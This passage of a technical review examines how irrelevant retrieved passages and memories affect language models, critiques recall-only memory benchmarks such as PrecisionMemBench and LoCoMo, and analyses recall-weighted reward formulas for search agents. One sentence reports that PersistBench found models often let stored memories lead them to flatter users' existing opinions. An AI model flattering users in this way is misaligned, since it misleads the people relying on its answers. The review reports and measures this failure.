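The size of these losses depends partly on how Lee and colleagues average the scores. They use a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to a model's lowest scores. By that measure, tailored distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 38% and that of the worst-affected model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, by 81%. With an ordinary average, the losses are 29% and 45%.

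The effect also varied by task and model. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than 2 points on SealQA, another retrieval test, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost less than 5 on MultihopRAG. Distractors written for a particular question are probably harder to ignore than most search results, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of an ordinary irrelevant passage.

Lee and colleagues built agents that could use a search tool and a calculator. On clean prompts, the agents scored higher than the same models without tools, but they scored lower when the prompt contained irrelevant text. The agents tended to treat this text as evidence and carry early mistakes into later steps. They also ran further searches based on it, which brought in more irrelevant material. An ordinary RAG system retrieves only once, so its mistakes cannot build up in this way.

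### Meaningless filler in frontier models

The best evidence that irrelevant text does little harm comes from *The Illusion of Robustness* by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026). They placed 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before questions from four benchmarks. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and that of GPT-5.4 by at most 2.1 points.

These steady averages hid changes in individual answers. Some questions became harder with the filler and others became easier, although it contained no information about any of them. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues estimated how often a model answered each question correctly with and without filler. For question i, let Δᵢ be its accuracy with filler minus its accuracy without. They then define two measures over N questions:

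Instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Worst-tail degradation = the average drop in accuracy among the 10% of questions with the largest drops

Suppose filler lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60% on one question and raises it from 40% to 70% on another. The average change is zero, but the instability is 30 points. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so Zhang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question with filler and 20 without. They then subtracted the change they would expect from chance alone.

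The table gives the largest value of each measure that they found for a model on any of the four benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Highest instability | Highest worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
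| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +8.5 | 13.6 | 34.4 |

GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that Zhang and colleagues ran without reasoning, but on one benchmark its accuracy still fell by an average of 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved by an average of 8.5 points on the same benchmark, yet had the highest instability of all.

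The affected questions differed from model to model. On one benchmark, the average correlation between the changes in any two models was 0.00, so a developer cannot use one model to predict which questions will be unreliable in another. By contrast, Amiraz and colleagues found that passages that distracted one model tended to distract the others too. This suggests that plausible passages mislead models because of their content, whereas filler seems to affect each model differently.

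Reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues ran most models without reasoning, and the rest at the lowest setting. Turning on a low level of reasoning in GPT-5.4 sharply reduced both measures, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. With Lee and colleagues' distractors, by contrast, accuracy fell when models reasoned for longer. The results may differ because longer reasoning gives a model more chance to catch calculation errors but also more chance to build on misleading text, and the made-up words Zhang and colleagues added contain nothing misleading to build on.

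Zhang and colleagues found that filler does close to zero harm to GPT-5.5's answers on average. This is much weaker evidence about retrieval, because their questions came with no relevant passage and the filler did not resemble anything a search system would return. They also tested GPT-5.4 with more natural text, including random web pages and earlier questions with answers, and found instability with every type, but they did not choose this text to match the topic of the question. It is therefore still unclear how much plausible distractors harm GPT-5.5.

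Search systems return the passages that look most relevant, so the irrelevant ones near the top of a list are more like the distractors of Amiraz and colleagues than like random letters. Irrelevant passages much further down may be closer to filler. A strong model might therefore tolerate a long list better than its length suggests, but still be misled by one or two plausible but irrelevant passages at the top.

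### Training models to ignore irrelevant text

Developers can also reduce the harm by training the language model, without changing what the search system returns. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, gives an example. To help the model handle long prompts, Yandex trained it on questions with documents that contained the answers. The model's scores on standard long-prompt benchmarks rose, but it came to rely too heavily on whatever documents it received.

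Yandex found that irrelevant passages harm a model's answers by asking it factual questions with and without related documents that did not contain the answer. The documents lowered the model's scores by 30–40% in relative terms. After Yandex added training examples with irrelevant context, the drop shrank to 10%. The standard benchmarks had been a poor proxy because scores on them improved while irrelevant text still harmed the model's answers. The 10% figure comes from Yandex's own test, which resembles the added training examples, so the drop could be larger with other kinds of irrelevant text.

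Training a model on prompts that contain irrelevant text can raise or lower its scores on such prompts, depending on the training method. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on prompts of this kind and then tested it with tailored distractors. Its average score before training was 24.6. Training it to imitate example answers lowered the score to 16.7, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting earlier skills. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the useful information in the prompt raised it to 33.4.

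Amiraz and colleagues had more success training on example answers when they chose the distractors carefully. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on ordinary search results or on a mixture that included the most distracting passages they could find, called hard distractors here. On Natural Questions, when the prompt contained no relevant passage, the model scored 12.8% before training, 21.0% after training on ordinary results and 32.0% after training with hard distractors. When the prompt did contain a relevant passage, the scores were 56.7%, 62.4% and 59.8%. Compared with training on ordinary results, training with hard distractors made the model much better at answering without a relevant passage but slightly worse at answering with one.

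## High recall and low precision in agent memory systems

A language model begins each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so developers who want an agent to remember give it a memory store. Software saves information from a conversation to the store, either as raw text or as short facts that a language model extracts. During a later conversation, the software searches the store and adds what it finds to the prompt.

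The read step is ordinary retrieval, so tuning a system only for recall does not penalise it for returning irrelevant records. Memory stores are also hard to search precisely. Most records in a store concern one person and their work, so they resemble one another, and outdated facts remain alongside the ones that replaced them.

### Benchmarks that grade only the answer

LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two widely used tests of agent memory, give a system a history of conversations and ask questions about it. Developers usually report how many of the model's answers are correct. A system can do well on this measure by giving the model nearly the whole history, if the model can find the answer in it.

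According to Vectorize's *Agent Memory Benchmark* (2026), recent models score competitively on most questions from both tests when everything is put in the prompt. Vectorize, which makes a memory system called Hindsight, attributes this to the tests' age. They date from a time when models could read about 32,000 tokens at once, too few for a long conversation, while the newest models can read a million.

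Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* points out that MemPalace could retrieve up to 50 results from a store of only 32 sessions, so it could return every session. Vectorize sells a competing product, but the arithmetic is easy to check. It estimates that a year of daily use would produce tens of thousands of sessions, far too many to fit in any prompt. A system would then have to select which sessions to retrieve, and a score on 32 sessions is little evidence of how well it would do that.

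A test that scores only the final answer detects irrelevant memories that make an answer worse. It misses those that don't affect this model's answer, though they still take time to process and could mislead a weaker model.

### PrecisionMemBench

Flynt (2026), in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval*, tests memory retrieval directly, without using a language model's answer. The benchmark, PrecisionMemBench, loads 35 short records, which Flynt calls beliefs, into a memory system. Most concern a software developer's tools and preferences. The benchmark then sends queries and checks which beliefs the system returns.

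A test case can list beliefs that the system must return and beliefs that it must not, and some cases allow only the beliefs on a short list. The system fails a case if it returns even one forbidden belief. Some of the 77 single-turn cases check whether a nickname such as "k8s" finds the belief about Kubernetes, a tool for running software on many machines. Others check that replaced beliefs stay out of the results, that one user's beliefs never reach another user, and that a new user with an empty store gets nothing back.

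Another 12 cases test longer sessions. In the main one, the user raises a topic, spends eight turns on unrelated matters and then goes back to the first topic. The drift score is the share of returned beliefs that came from the unrelated turns, not counting beliefs the system always includes.

Flynt ran 13 configurations, including plain vector search, which only compares embeddings, and Tenure, a memory system Flynt built. The table shows ten of them. Its third column of figures gives the number of passes on cases that require a system to find particular beliefs. Tenure passed 43 of these cases.

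| System | Recall | Precision | Retrieval cases passed | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 43 | 0.00 |
| Open Knowledge Format | 0.91 | 0.47 | 18 | 0.22 |
| Supermemory | 0.71 | 0.22 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Agentmemory | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Gbrain | 0.17 | 0.14 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Zep | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Plain vector search | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Hindsight | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.93 |
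| Mem0 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Cognee | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 |

Plain vector search and Hindsight matched Tenure on recall, but neither passed any retrieval cases. Nine of the 13 configurations passed none. Open Knowledge Format, the best of Tenure's rivals, is a set of files rather than a search engine. A language model looks at the list of files and chooses which to open, so it doesn't have to retrieve a fixed number. Open Knowledge Format is also slow, with a median query time of 3.5 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds for vector search.

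One query to Mem0 shows where a precision of 0.06 comes from. The query was "what are the auth service dependencies and failure modes?" and two beliefs were relevant, one recording that the authentication service depends on the database Redis and one about Redis itself. Mem0 had stored the first of these accurately. It returned 18 beliefs, and only that one was relevant:

Precision = 1/18 = 0.056

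Recall = 1/2 = 0.5

The rest included beliefs about code formatting, the user's communication style and a database library the user no longer used. (Flynt counts 16 irrelevant beliefs, but a precision of 0.056 implies 17.) For a second query, "session backend dependency graph", Mem0 again returned 18 beliefs, this time including both relevant ones. Recall rose to 1.0 and precision to 0.111 (2/18).

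### Reading the low precision scores

Tenure's perfect score is weak evidence that it would do as well elsewhere, because Flynt designed both the system and the test. Tenure matches words in the query against a belief's name and a list of aliases, not against the belief's text, and Flynt recommends writing aliases to fit the queries one expects. The aliases for the authentication belief include "auth" and "session backend", and each of the two queries above contains one of them. A user who chose a synonym missing from the list would get nothing until the system learned it, a trade-off Flynt accepts for the sake of precision. Flynt did help the rival systems in one way, by applying some of Tenure's own filters to their results.

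The rivals' low scores also depend on how many results they return, and most of them ran on their default settings. Daga's *Solving the Precision-Recall Tradeoff*, a post from the company behind Supermemory, gives the usual limit as 10 or 20. When only one belief is relevant, a system that returns 10 cannot exceed a precision of 0.10, and one that returns 20 cannot exceed 0.05, even if it always ranks the relevant belief first. Both Mem0 results contained 18 beliefs, as did the Hindsight results that Flynt describes, which suggests a preset limit. Eighteen is more than half of this store. It would be a small fraction of a store of 10,000 beliefs, but precision could be just as low.

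The same arithmetic weakens Flynt's finding about embedding models. Flynt ran plain vector search with three models, with embeddings of 768 to 4,096 dimensions. The largest model took about 26 times as long per query as the smallest, but all three had a precision of 0.09 and a recall of 1.0, and passed the same number of cases. Flynt concludes that a better embedding model cannot separate relevant beliefs from others on the same subject. However, precision doesn't depend on the order of the results. If the limit is high enough to include every relevant belief with all three models, a better model could rank those beliefs higher without changing either score.

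The main session case provides slight evidence of this. Near its end, vector search ranked the correct Redis belief first but also returned all seven forbidden beliefs. Stopping after the first result would have excluded them all.

The drift scores mostly repeat the precision scores, so they add little further evidence. For seven systems, including Mem0, Zep, Hindsight and vector search, the drift score and precision in the session cases add up to exactly 1, so every irrelevant belief counted as drift. Flynt writes that the rivals "degrade sharply" under drift. Yet their precision in sessions was close to their precision on single queries. Mem0 scored 0.06 on both, and Zep scored 0.11 in sessions and 0.09 on single queries. Gbrain's perfect drift score has a different cause. It passed only one of the 12 session cases and has no precision figure for them, as would happen if it returned nothing.

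Some details of the paper also conflict. Hindsight's average recall is 1.00, but Flynt describes queries on which it missed the correct belief entirely. The abstract gives the memory systems' precision as 0.05 to 0.08, but only four of the twelve rival configurations that Flynt tested fall in that range. Flynt revised the paper after May 2026, and these passages may describe earlier runs. The broad pattern of high recall and low precision does not depend on these details.

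### Whether the pursuit of recall caused it

PrecisionMemBench measures these systems at one point in time, so it does not show that optimising for recall caused their low precision. Developers might have picked a limit of 10 or 20 out of habit, or because a strong model coped well with the extra text. Establishing the cause would require following a system over time to see whether its precision fell as its developers tuned it for recall.

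The closest example of such a history runs in the opposite direction. Gbrain's developers copied the PrecisionMemBench scorer into their own test suite and, Flynt reports, published results from it alongside a new retrieval feature. This suggests that a score that counts irrelevant results can influence what a team builds, though it does not establish that the score prompted the feature. Gbrain is also an awkward example because its main fault in Flynt's tests was low recall, at 0.17. The developers of Qbrin and YourMemory have adopted the scorer too, but Flynt does not count any of the three teams' published results as verified.

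### Whether precision predicts correct answers

Low precision matters less if irrelevant memories do little harm. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much harm they do. In the first, *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) combined three ways of storing LoCoMo conversations with three ways of searching them. Each of the nine combinations returned five memories to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for each of 1,540 questions. Precision at 5 ranged from 10.6% to 29.4% and accuracy from 49.4% to 81.1%, and the correlation between them was 0.98.

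Every combination returned five memories, so precision could rise only when the search found more relevant ones, which also raises recall. The correlation therefore cannot separate the benefit of relevant memories from the harm of irrelevant ones. The results for raw conversation text, in percent, suggest that the benefit accounts for most of the correlation.

| Search method | Precision at 5 | Correct answers | Wrong: too little retrieved | Wrong despite a relevant memory |
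|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.8 | 59.2 | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Embeddings | 25.5 | 77.9 | 15.8 | 5.4 |
| Both, reordered by a language model | 29.4 | 81.1 | 11.4 | 6.2 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy rose by 22 points and failures to retrieve enough information fell by 24. Distraction by irrelevant memories could plausibly explain only the errors the model made despite having a relevant memory. Those errors stayed between 5% and 6% across these rows and never exceeded 8.1% in any of the nine combinations. Even the best combination gave the model about 3.5 irrelevant memories for every 1.5 relevant ones, yet the model answered four in five questions correctly.

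This study is also relevant to Tenure, which relies on BM25. Averaged over the three ways of storing conversations, BM25 had the lowest accuracy, at 57.1%, compared with 73.4% for embeddings. BM25 fails when a question uses different words from the stored text. Tenure avoids that problem only where someone has written the right aliases.

*What Should an Agent Remember?* (Huang, 2026) measured the effect of irrelevant facts more directly and reached an opposing result. Huang gave a language model ten one-line facts in the form "The *slot* is *value*", each with a different slot, and asked for one of the values. The model answered 74.7% of 300 questions correctly when it saw only the required fact and 73.7% when it saw all ten. The nine irrelevant facts therefore lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, or three questions, which is too small a difference to distinguish from no effect.

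Huang uses this result to defend recall as the main metric. When the required fact reached the model, accuracy was between 70.7% and 74.7%, regardless of how many other facts came with it. Accuracy was therefore roughly proportional to recall, and counting the irrelevant facts would have added little.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different parts of the inclusion threshold, h / (b + h). Yuan and colleagues' correlation mainly reflects b, the benefit of finding a relevant memory. Huang's comparison keeps the relevant fact in the prompt, so it measures h, the harm of an irrelevant one. Huang's model answered nothing correctly without any facts, so b was about 75 points, while h was about 0.1 points per irrelevant fact. These figures give a threshold of roughly 0.0015, so a memory with a one in 500 chance of being relevant would be worth returning. The earlier experiment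 with Llama 2 and a search-engine distractor gave a threshold of about 0.2, more than a hundred times higher.

The kind of irrelevant fact in Huang's prompts probably explains this gap. Each question named its slot, and only one fact in the prompt mentioned that slot, so no other fact looked like an answer. The prompts were also only ten lines long. The strength of the reader model cannot explain the gap, because Huang used FLAN-T5-large, a small and fairly old model, and distractors usually reduce small models' accuracy more. Huang repeated the retrieval tests on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, but did not measure a language model's answers there, so there is no equivalent of the 1.0-point figure for natural text.

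Real memory stores contain distractors that are more plausible than those in Huang's test. If a user has moved from Berlin to Lisbon and asks for a nearby restaurant, nine memories about music and programming would probably do no harm, as in that test. But one old memory that gives the user's home as Berlin could change the answer. Even a strong model might follow it, because nothing in its text shows that it is out of date.

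The harm from low precision still depends on what reads the retrieved memories. GPT-5-mini evidently tolerated three or four irrelevant memories from LoCoMo, though Yuan and colleagues never tested it with fewer. Flynt adds that some systems pass retrieved memories to ordinary software, such as a rules engine, which cannot select the right one from 18 records. For such a system, an irrelevant record may do as much harm as a missing one.

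### Tests for memories that should stay out

Precision penalises an outdated memory about Berlin and a harmless one about music equally. A forbidden-item test instead lists records that the system must not return, which in PrecisionMemBench include replaced beliefs and other users' data. A system can pass such a test by returning nothing, so PrecisionMemBench also lists beliefs that the system must return. Whoever writes the test must also foresee which records would do harm.

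Other benchmarks apply the idea to the model's answers. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* describes FAMA, a score based on what an answer should contain (the user's current situation) and what it should not (facts that have since changed). Three language models judge each item, and their majority verdict agreed with human annotators 88.3% of the time. FAMA misses an outdated memory that the system retrieved but the model did not use, which PrecisionMemBench would count, but it does record whether outdated memories made the answer worse.

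*PersistBench* (2026) tests 18 models on stored memories that should not affect their answers. The median failure rate was 53% in cases where a memory from one part of a user's life was out of place in another, and 97% in cases where memories could lead the model to flatter the user's existing opinions. Both sets of cases target known weaknesses, so the rates do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

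Developers can also keep harmful memories out at the write step. *AI Memory Benchmarks Favor Recall, but Products Need Precision* (2026), a commentary, argues that they should store less, because a missing memory usually means the user has to repeat one explanation, while a wrong one can distort answers for weeks. If a wrong memory does three times as much harm as a useful one does good, the system should save a memory only when it is at least 75% sure the user will want it. The commentary cites a Mem0 user whose store grew to 10,134 memories in 32 days. A manual clean-up left 224, about 2%, and only 38 of those needed no correction.

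Storing less can lose facts that no search can recover. When Huang limited a store to the five most recent of ten facts, a keyword search missed the required fact on 319 of 600 queries, and in every case the store had already discarded it. Forgetting also affects existing products. Genies found that the remembering score of the memory system MemoBase fell from 43.6 to 15.2 when the history grew from weeks to a quarter of a year.

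## Training search agents on recall-weighted rewards

It is unclear whether tuning for recall caused the low precision of agent memory systems. The incentive is easier to examine in search agents trained by reinforcement learning, because developers have to write it as a reward formula.

During training, the agent attempts each question several times. Each attempt, or run, is a sequence of searches that ends with a set of documents, and software gives the whole run a single score. Training then makes the choices in higher-scoring runs more likely and those in lower-scoring runs less likely. Only differences in score between runs on the same question matter, so the agent learns nothing from a question if every run gets the same score. Because the score doesn't show which steps helped, training also makes good searches in a low-scoring run less likely.

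### The reward for Context-1

Context-1 is a 20-billion-parameter search agent that Chroma (2026), a database company, built from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. It finds documents for a larger model, which writes the answer. The agent can search a collection, look for exact text patterns, read documents, and prune passages from its own prompt to make room for more.

Chroma first trained the agent to imitate runs by larger models. It chose these runs mainly by recall, with no requirement for precision. It then trained the agent with reinforcement learning, using eight runs per question and a reward with three positive terms and two penalties.

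| Term | How it works | Behaviour it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| F-beta score of the returned documents | Recall weighs 16 times as much as precision at first, and 4 times as much later | Returning every document the agent comes across |
| Trajectory recall | Credit for relevant documents seen at any point in the run, even if the agent later prunes them | Stopping after one or two broad searches |
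| Answer bonus | 1.0 for returning a passage that contains the answer | Collecting documents on the right topic that lack the answer |
| Pruning penalty | 0.1 for each pruning call beyond three in a row, up to 0.5 | Pruning one passage at a time |
| Length penalty | Rises from 0 at 64 turns to 0.5 at 128 | Searching on after searches stop finding much |

Irrelevant documents in the output can lower the F-beta score, but not trajectory recall or the answer bonus. The precision term in F-beta is therefore the only part of the reward that directly discourages the agent from including every document it finds.

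Chroma favoured recall because Context-1 works like the first pass of a two-pass search, and the larger model then filters the results. The heavy weight on recall early in training encourages the agent to explore widely, and the lower weight later encourages it to be more selective.

### How the weight on recall sets the number of documents

Weighting recall 16 times as much as precision means setting β to 4, and weighting it 4 times as much means setting β to 2. The effect is easier to see if the F-beta formula uses counts. When a question has N relevant documents and a system returns n documents, t of them relevant,

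F-beta = (1 + β²) × t / (β² × N + n)

Each irrelevant document lowers the score by adding one to n, but a large β makes the rest of the denominator so large that one more document hardly changes the score.

The table applies this to the three systems compared earlier, which all search for 5 relevant documents. System A returns 4 of them and 1 irrelevant document, B returns all 5 and 15 irrelevant ones, and C returns the whole collection of 1,000 documents. The last column gives the largest number of irrelevant documents a system could return with all 5 relevant ones and still beat A.

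| β | A | B | C | Most irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.02 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 2 |

The F-beta term would have scored B above A at the start of Context-1's training and A above B by the end, although neither system's documents had changed. Whether one more relevant document is worth 14 more irrelevant ones depends only on the weight. C does not score highest under any of the three weights, so even a reward that strongly favours recall can prevent an agent from returning everything.

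The formula also implies an inclusion threshold. If a system's current score is F, adding a document with probability p of being relevant raises its expected score when

p > F / (1 + β²)

At a score of 0.80, the threshold is about 0.05 for β = 4, 0.16 for β = 2 and 0.40 for β = 1. A relevant document then raises the score about 20, 5 and 1.5 times as much, respectively, as an irrelevant one lowers it.

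This threshold falls when the system is doing badly, whereas one based on fixed penalties would stay the same. With β = 2, it drops from 0.16 to 0.06 when the score is 0.30. The reward therefore encourages an agent to return less promising documents on hard questions, even though a distractor may do the reader just as much harm there.

The best weight depends on the documents and on the model that reads them. The inclusion thresholds estimated earlier for two models and two kinds of irrelevant text differed by more than a factor of 100. Chroma does not report measuring how much irrelevant text harms the models that would read Context-1's output, so its weights of 16 and 4 are based on a general argument for recall.

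### Results for Context-1

Context-1 improved on its base model on every measure that Chroma reports for the two.

| Measure | gpt-oss-20b | Context-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory recall | 0.640 | 0.739 |
| Output recall | 0.361 | 0.641 |
| F1 | 0.307 | 0.487 |
| Final answer found | 0.541 | 0.798 |
| Pruning accuracy | 0.824 | 0.941 |

Most of the gain in output recall came from keeping relevant documents that the agent had already seen. Trajectory recall rose by 10 percentage points and output recall by 28. Dividing average output recall by average trajectory recall suggests that the base model returned about 56% of the relevant documents it saw, while Context-1 returned about 87%.

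Chroma does not report precision separately, but a lower limit can be calculated from recall and F1. With a recall of 0.641 and an F1 of 0.487, Context-1's average precision must be at least 0.39. The same calculation gives at least 0.27 for the base model. Because both figures are minimums, they cannot establish that precision rose, but they do show that training with a heavy weight on recall did not make the agent return everything it found.

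The report contains no experiments that remove one part of the reward to measure its effect (ablations). Chroma writes that an agent without trajectory recall "can converge" on one or two broad searches, but gives no results from such an agent. During training, Chroma both lowered β and moved from easier to harder questions. The before-and-after figures combine the effects of both changes with those of the earlier imitation training, so they cannot show whether lowering β made the agent more selective.

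### A success measure that ignores extra documents

Like recall, Chroma's main measure of success, "final answer found", does not penalise extra documents. A run succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the documents returned. Chroma chose this measure over checking a larger model's answers because either the search or that model could be at fault for a wrong answer. Checking answers would also have required another model call for every training run.

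The gap matters for one of Chroma's comparisons. Chroma ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as search agents with either a 24,000-token budget and a pruning tool or a 200,000-token budget and no pruning tool. Across nine benchmarks, which appear to use final answer found, the larger budget gave a higher score in 19 of 27 comparisons, the same score in 7 and a lower one in 1. On financial filings, for example, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.65 to 0.80.

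Chroma explains that repeated prompts to prune or finish made the models stop early, while models without these prompts searched more and retrieved more documents. The extra searches help if they find the answer, but the measure counts only that benefit, not any harm from the additional documents.

One of Chroma's tests could detect such harm. Chroma gave the retrieved documents to Claude Opus 4.6 and scored its answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic problems. With the larger budget, the answers improved when Sonnet 4.5 did the searching but became slightly worse when GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5 did. This is weak evidence that the extra documents did harm, because the choice of search agent made less difference on these questions than on the other benchmarks. Still, the clear advantage of the larger budget disappeared when Chroma scored answers.

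Chroma also tested a version of Context-1 that merges the results of four runs. It scored 0.82 on financial filings, compared with 0.64 for a single run. A merged list can contain more documents than any one run returned, so part of this gain may also come with a drawback that the measure does not count.

### Harness-1

All four authors of the Context-1 report also worked on a later agent built from the same base model. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, moved routine record-keeping out of the model and into the surrounding software, which tracks the documents the agent has seen and those it has chosen to keep. The reward uses β = 2 throughout:

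Reward = 0.7 × F2 + 0.3 × trajectory recall + 0.8 × answer recall + 0.4 × answer recall over the whole run + 1.0 if the agent keeps any answer document + up to 0.15 for using varied tools − penalties

Answer recall is the share of answer-bearing documents that the agent keeps. The penalties are up to 0.35 for seeing answer documents but not keeping them, and up to 0.02 for long runs.

This reward favours keeping documents more strongly than the weight of 4 on recall would alone. An irrelevant document can lower only the F2 term, which is worth at most 0.7. The recall terms and the answer bonus are together worth up to 2.5.

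Suppose an agent has kept the same five documents as System A, and the relevant document it lacks is the only one with the answer. Keeping that document would raise the reward by about 2.26, while keeping an irrelevant one would lower it by about 0.02. To maximise its reward, the agent should therefore keep any candidate with at least roughly a 1% chance of being the missing document. Under F2 alone, the threshold would be 16%.

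A 30-document limit caps how much this incentive can inflate the output. The reward also discourages abstention, since an agent that returns nothing scores −0.2 even if nothing relevant exists. Jiang and colleagues say their work does not cover questions with missing evidence.

Harness-1 averaged 0.730 recall across eight benchmarks, compared with about 0.60 for Context-1. The main results omit precision, which Jiang and colleagues call secondary because output size is part of the agent's design. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two agents differ in their software and training data.

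Jiang and colleagues did test one reward term separately, the bonus for using varied tools. Without it, the agent was still rewarded for finding documents, but it issued many searches and neglected to check and select from the results. Its recall levelled off at about 0.53, compared with 0.60 with the bonus.

Another experiment found a small conflict between recall and answer quality. Harness-1 removes near-duplicate documents, some of which the benchmark counts as relevant. Turning this off raised recall from 0.584 to 0.611 on 100 questions, so a developer choosing by recall would have turned it off. But when other models wrote answers from the retrieved documents, the version that removed duplicates did better on most of the questions where the two versions differed.

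Recall was a better guide to answer accuracy when the differences between systems were large. Jiang and colleagues gave each agent's documents to four frontier models and found that the models generally answered more questions correctly with documents from agents that had better search scores.

### InfoAgent's recall bonus

Some developers reward an agent for its final answer and add recall only as a supplement. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter agent to search and answer questions. Its basic reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This signal is sparse, because a run that finds nearly all the evidence but answers incorrectly gets the same reward as an incorrect run that finds none.

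To give failed runs partial credit, Zhang and colleagues tried adding a term to the reward and capping the total at 1. The term was λ times the share of target entities, such as people and places in the chain of clues, that appeared anywhere in the run. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No bonus (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
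| BrowseComp | 15.3 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Xbench-DS | 40.9 | 39.6 | 37.5 |

The bonus did not improve accuracy on any of them. With λ at 0.9, the average reward during training was about 0.2 higher than without the bonus, but accuracy on the training questions was about the same. Part of that increase is automatic, since the bonus adds points to failed runs even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Anyone who tracked only the reward could have mistaken the increase for progress.

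Zhang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The bonus applied to the whole run, so the step that found an entity received no clear credit, and the training questions may have been easy enough for the basic reward to suffice. The bonus may also have reduced the incentive to answer correctly. At λ = 0.9, a run that found every entity but answered wrongly earned 0.9, almost as much as a correct one.

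This result shows that a denser signal is not always more useful, but it does not show that recall bonuses are useless. The drop on BrowseComp was less than one point, and InfoAgent's bonus rewarded seeing evidence, whereas Context-1 and Harness-1 also reward returning it.

### Rewarding useful documents by their effect on the answer

A reward based on the final answer can penalise retrieving a distractor that misleads the reader, which recall does not. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to agent memory in *MemSifter*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rank past sessions for a larger working model, and based the reward on how much those sessions improved the working model's answer.

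For each ranking, the working model answers with no sessions and then with the top 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 10. The reward adds up the change in score at each step, giving less weight to changes further down:

Reward = sum of (score with top k − score at the previous step) / log₂(k + 1)

Suppose the working model fails without memory but succeeds with the first session and keeps succeeding through all ten. The reward is then 1. If a misleading session in fourth or fifth place instead makes the answer wrong from then on, the score falls by 1 at k = 5. That step has a weight of 0.39, so the reward drops to 0.61. Recall is the same in both cases.

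The reward can teach the model to rank a harmful session lower, but not to return a shorter list, because MemSifter always selects ten sessions. Ten worked reasonably well in tests. On LoCoMo, the answer score was 40.0 with three sessions, 41.8 with ten and 41.5 with fifteen. Scores on two other datasets also fell slightly from ten to fifteen, which recall could not have shown.

The feedback takes a lot of computation and is often uninformative early in training. Each ranking requires seven calls to the working model, or about 200,000 over the whole of training. Tan and colleagues estimate that these calls cost only about $40 because they used a cheap working model, but training also took about 96 hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. Chroma's objection to the cost of checking answers would carry more weight if the working model were a frontier model. To avoid instability at the start,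 they also rewarded agreement with existing relevance labels, then phased this out after the first pass through the data.

Answer-based feedback is also noisy when a search has many steps. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a retriever, which matches a search agent's queries to passages. For each query, the agent continued separately from each of 20 candidate passages until it gave a final answer. This identifies passages that seem relevant but lead the agent to a wrong answer. However, it requires 20 continuations per query, and a correct answer may owe more to a later search than to the passage being tested.

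Liu and colleagues therefore also asked a language model to score each passage's relevance to the query. A passage could serve as a positive example only if the agent reached the correct answer and the passage scored at least 60 out of 100. They then trained the retriever to prefer these passages to the others, using supervised comparisons instead of reinforcement learning.

With both signals, the agent answered an average of 42.3% of questions correctly across seven benchmarks. Accuracy fell to 41.1% without the final-answer signal and to 40.6% without the relevance scores. The final-answer signal was useful but not good enough to replace relevance judgements. Liu and colleagues tested each passage alone, so their method could not detect harm that arises only when several passages appear together.

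## Retrieval metrics that count harm

Scoring search results by the answers they lead to penalises harmful passages, but it requires running the reader model on every list of results. Changing the retrieval metric so that irrelevant passages lower the score takes less computation. Several metrics do this, but they differ in which irrelevant passages they count and how heavily, and most of them introduce a new way for poor results to score well.

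### Precision, F1 and nDCG

Precision penalises irrelevant items, but used alone it makes a system return too little. The expected precision of a list is the average probability that its items are relevant, so adding a less promising item to the top candidate lowers it. For the ten hypothetical candidates that illustrated the inclusion threshold, expected precision is 0.95 for the top candidate alone and about 0.83 for the top two. A system maximising precision would return only the top candidate, even if the question had five relevant documents.

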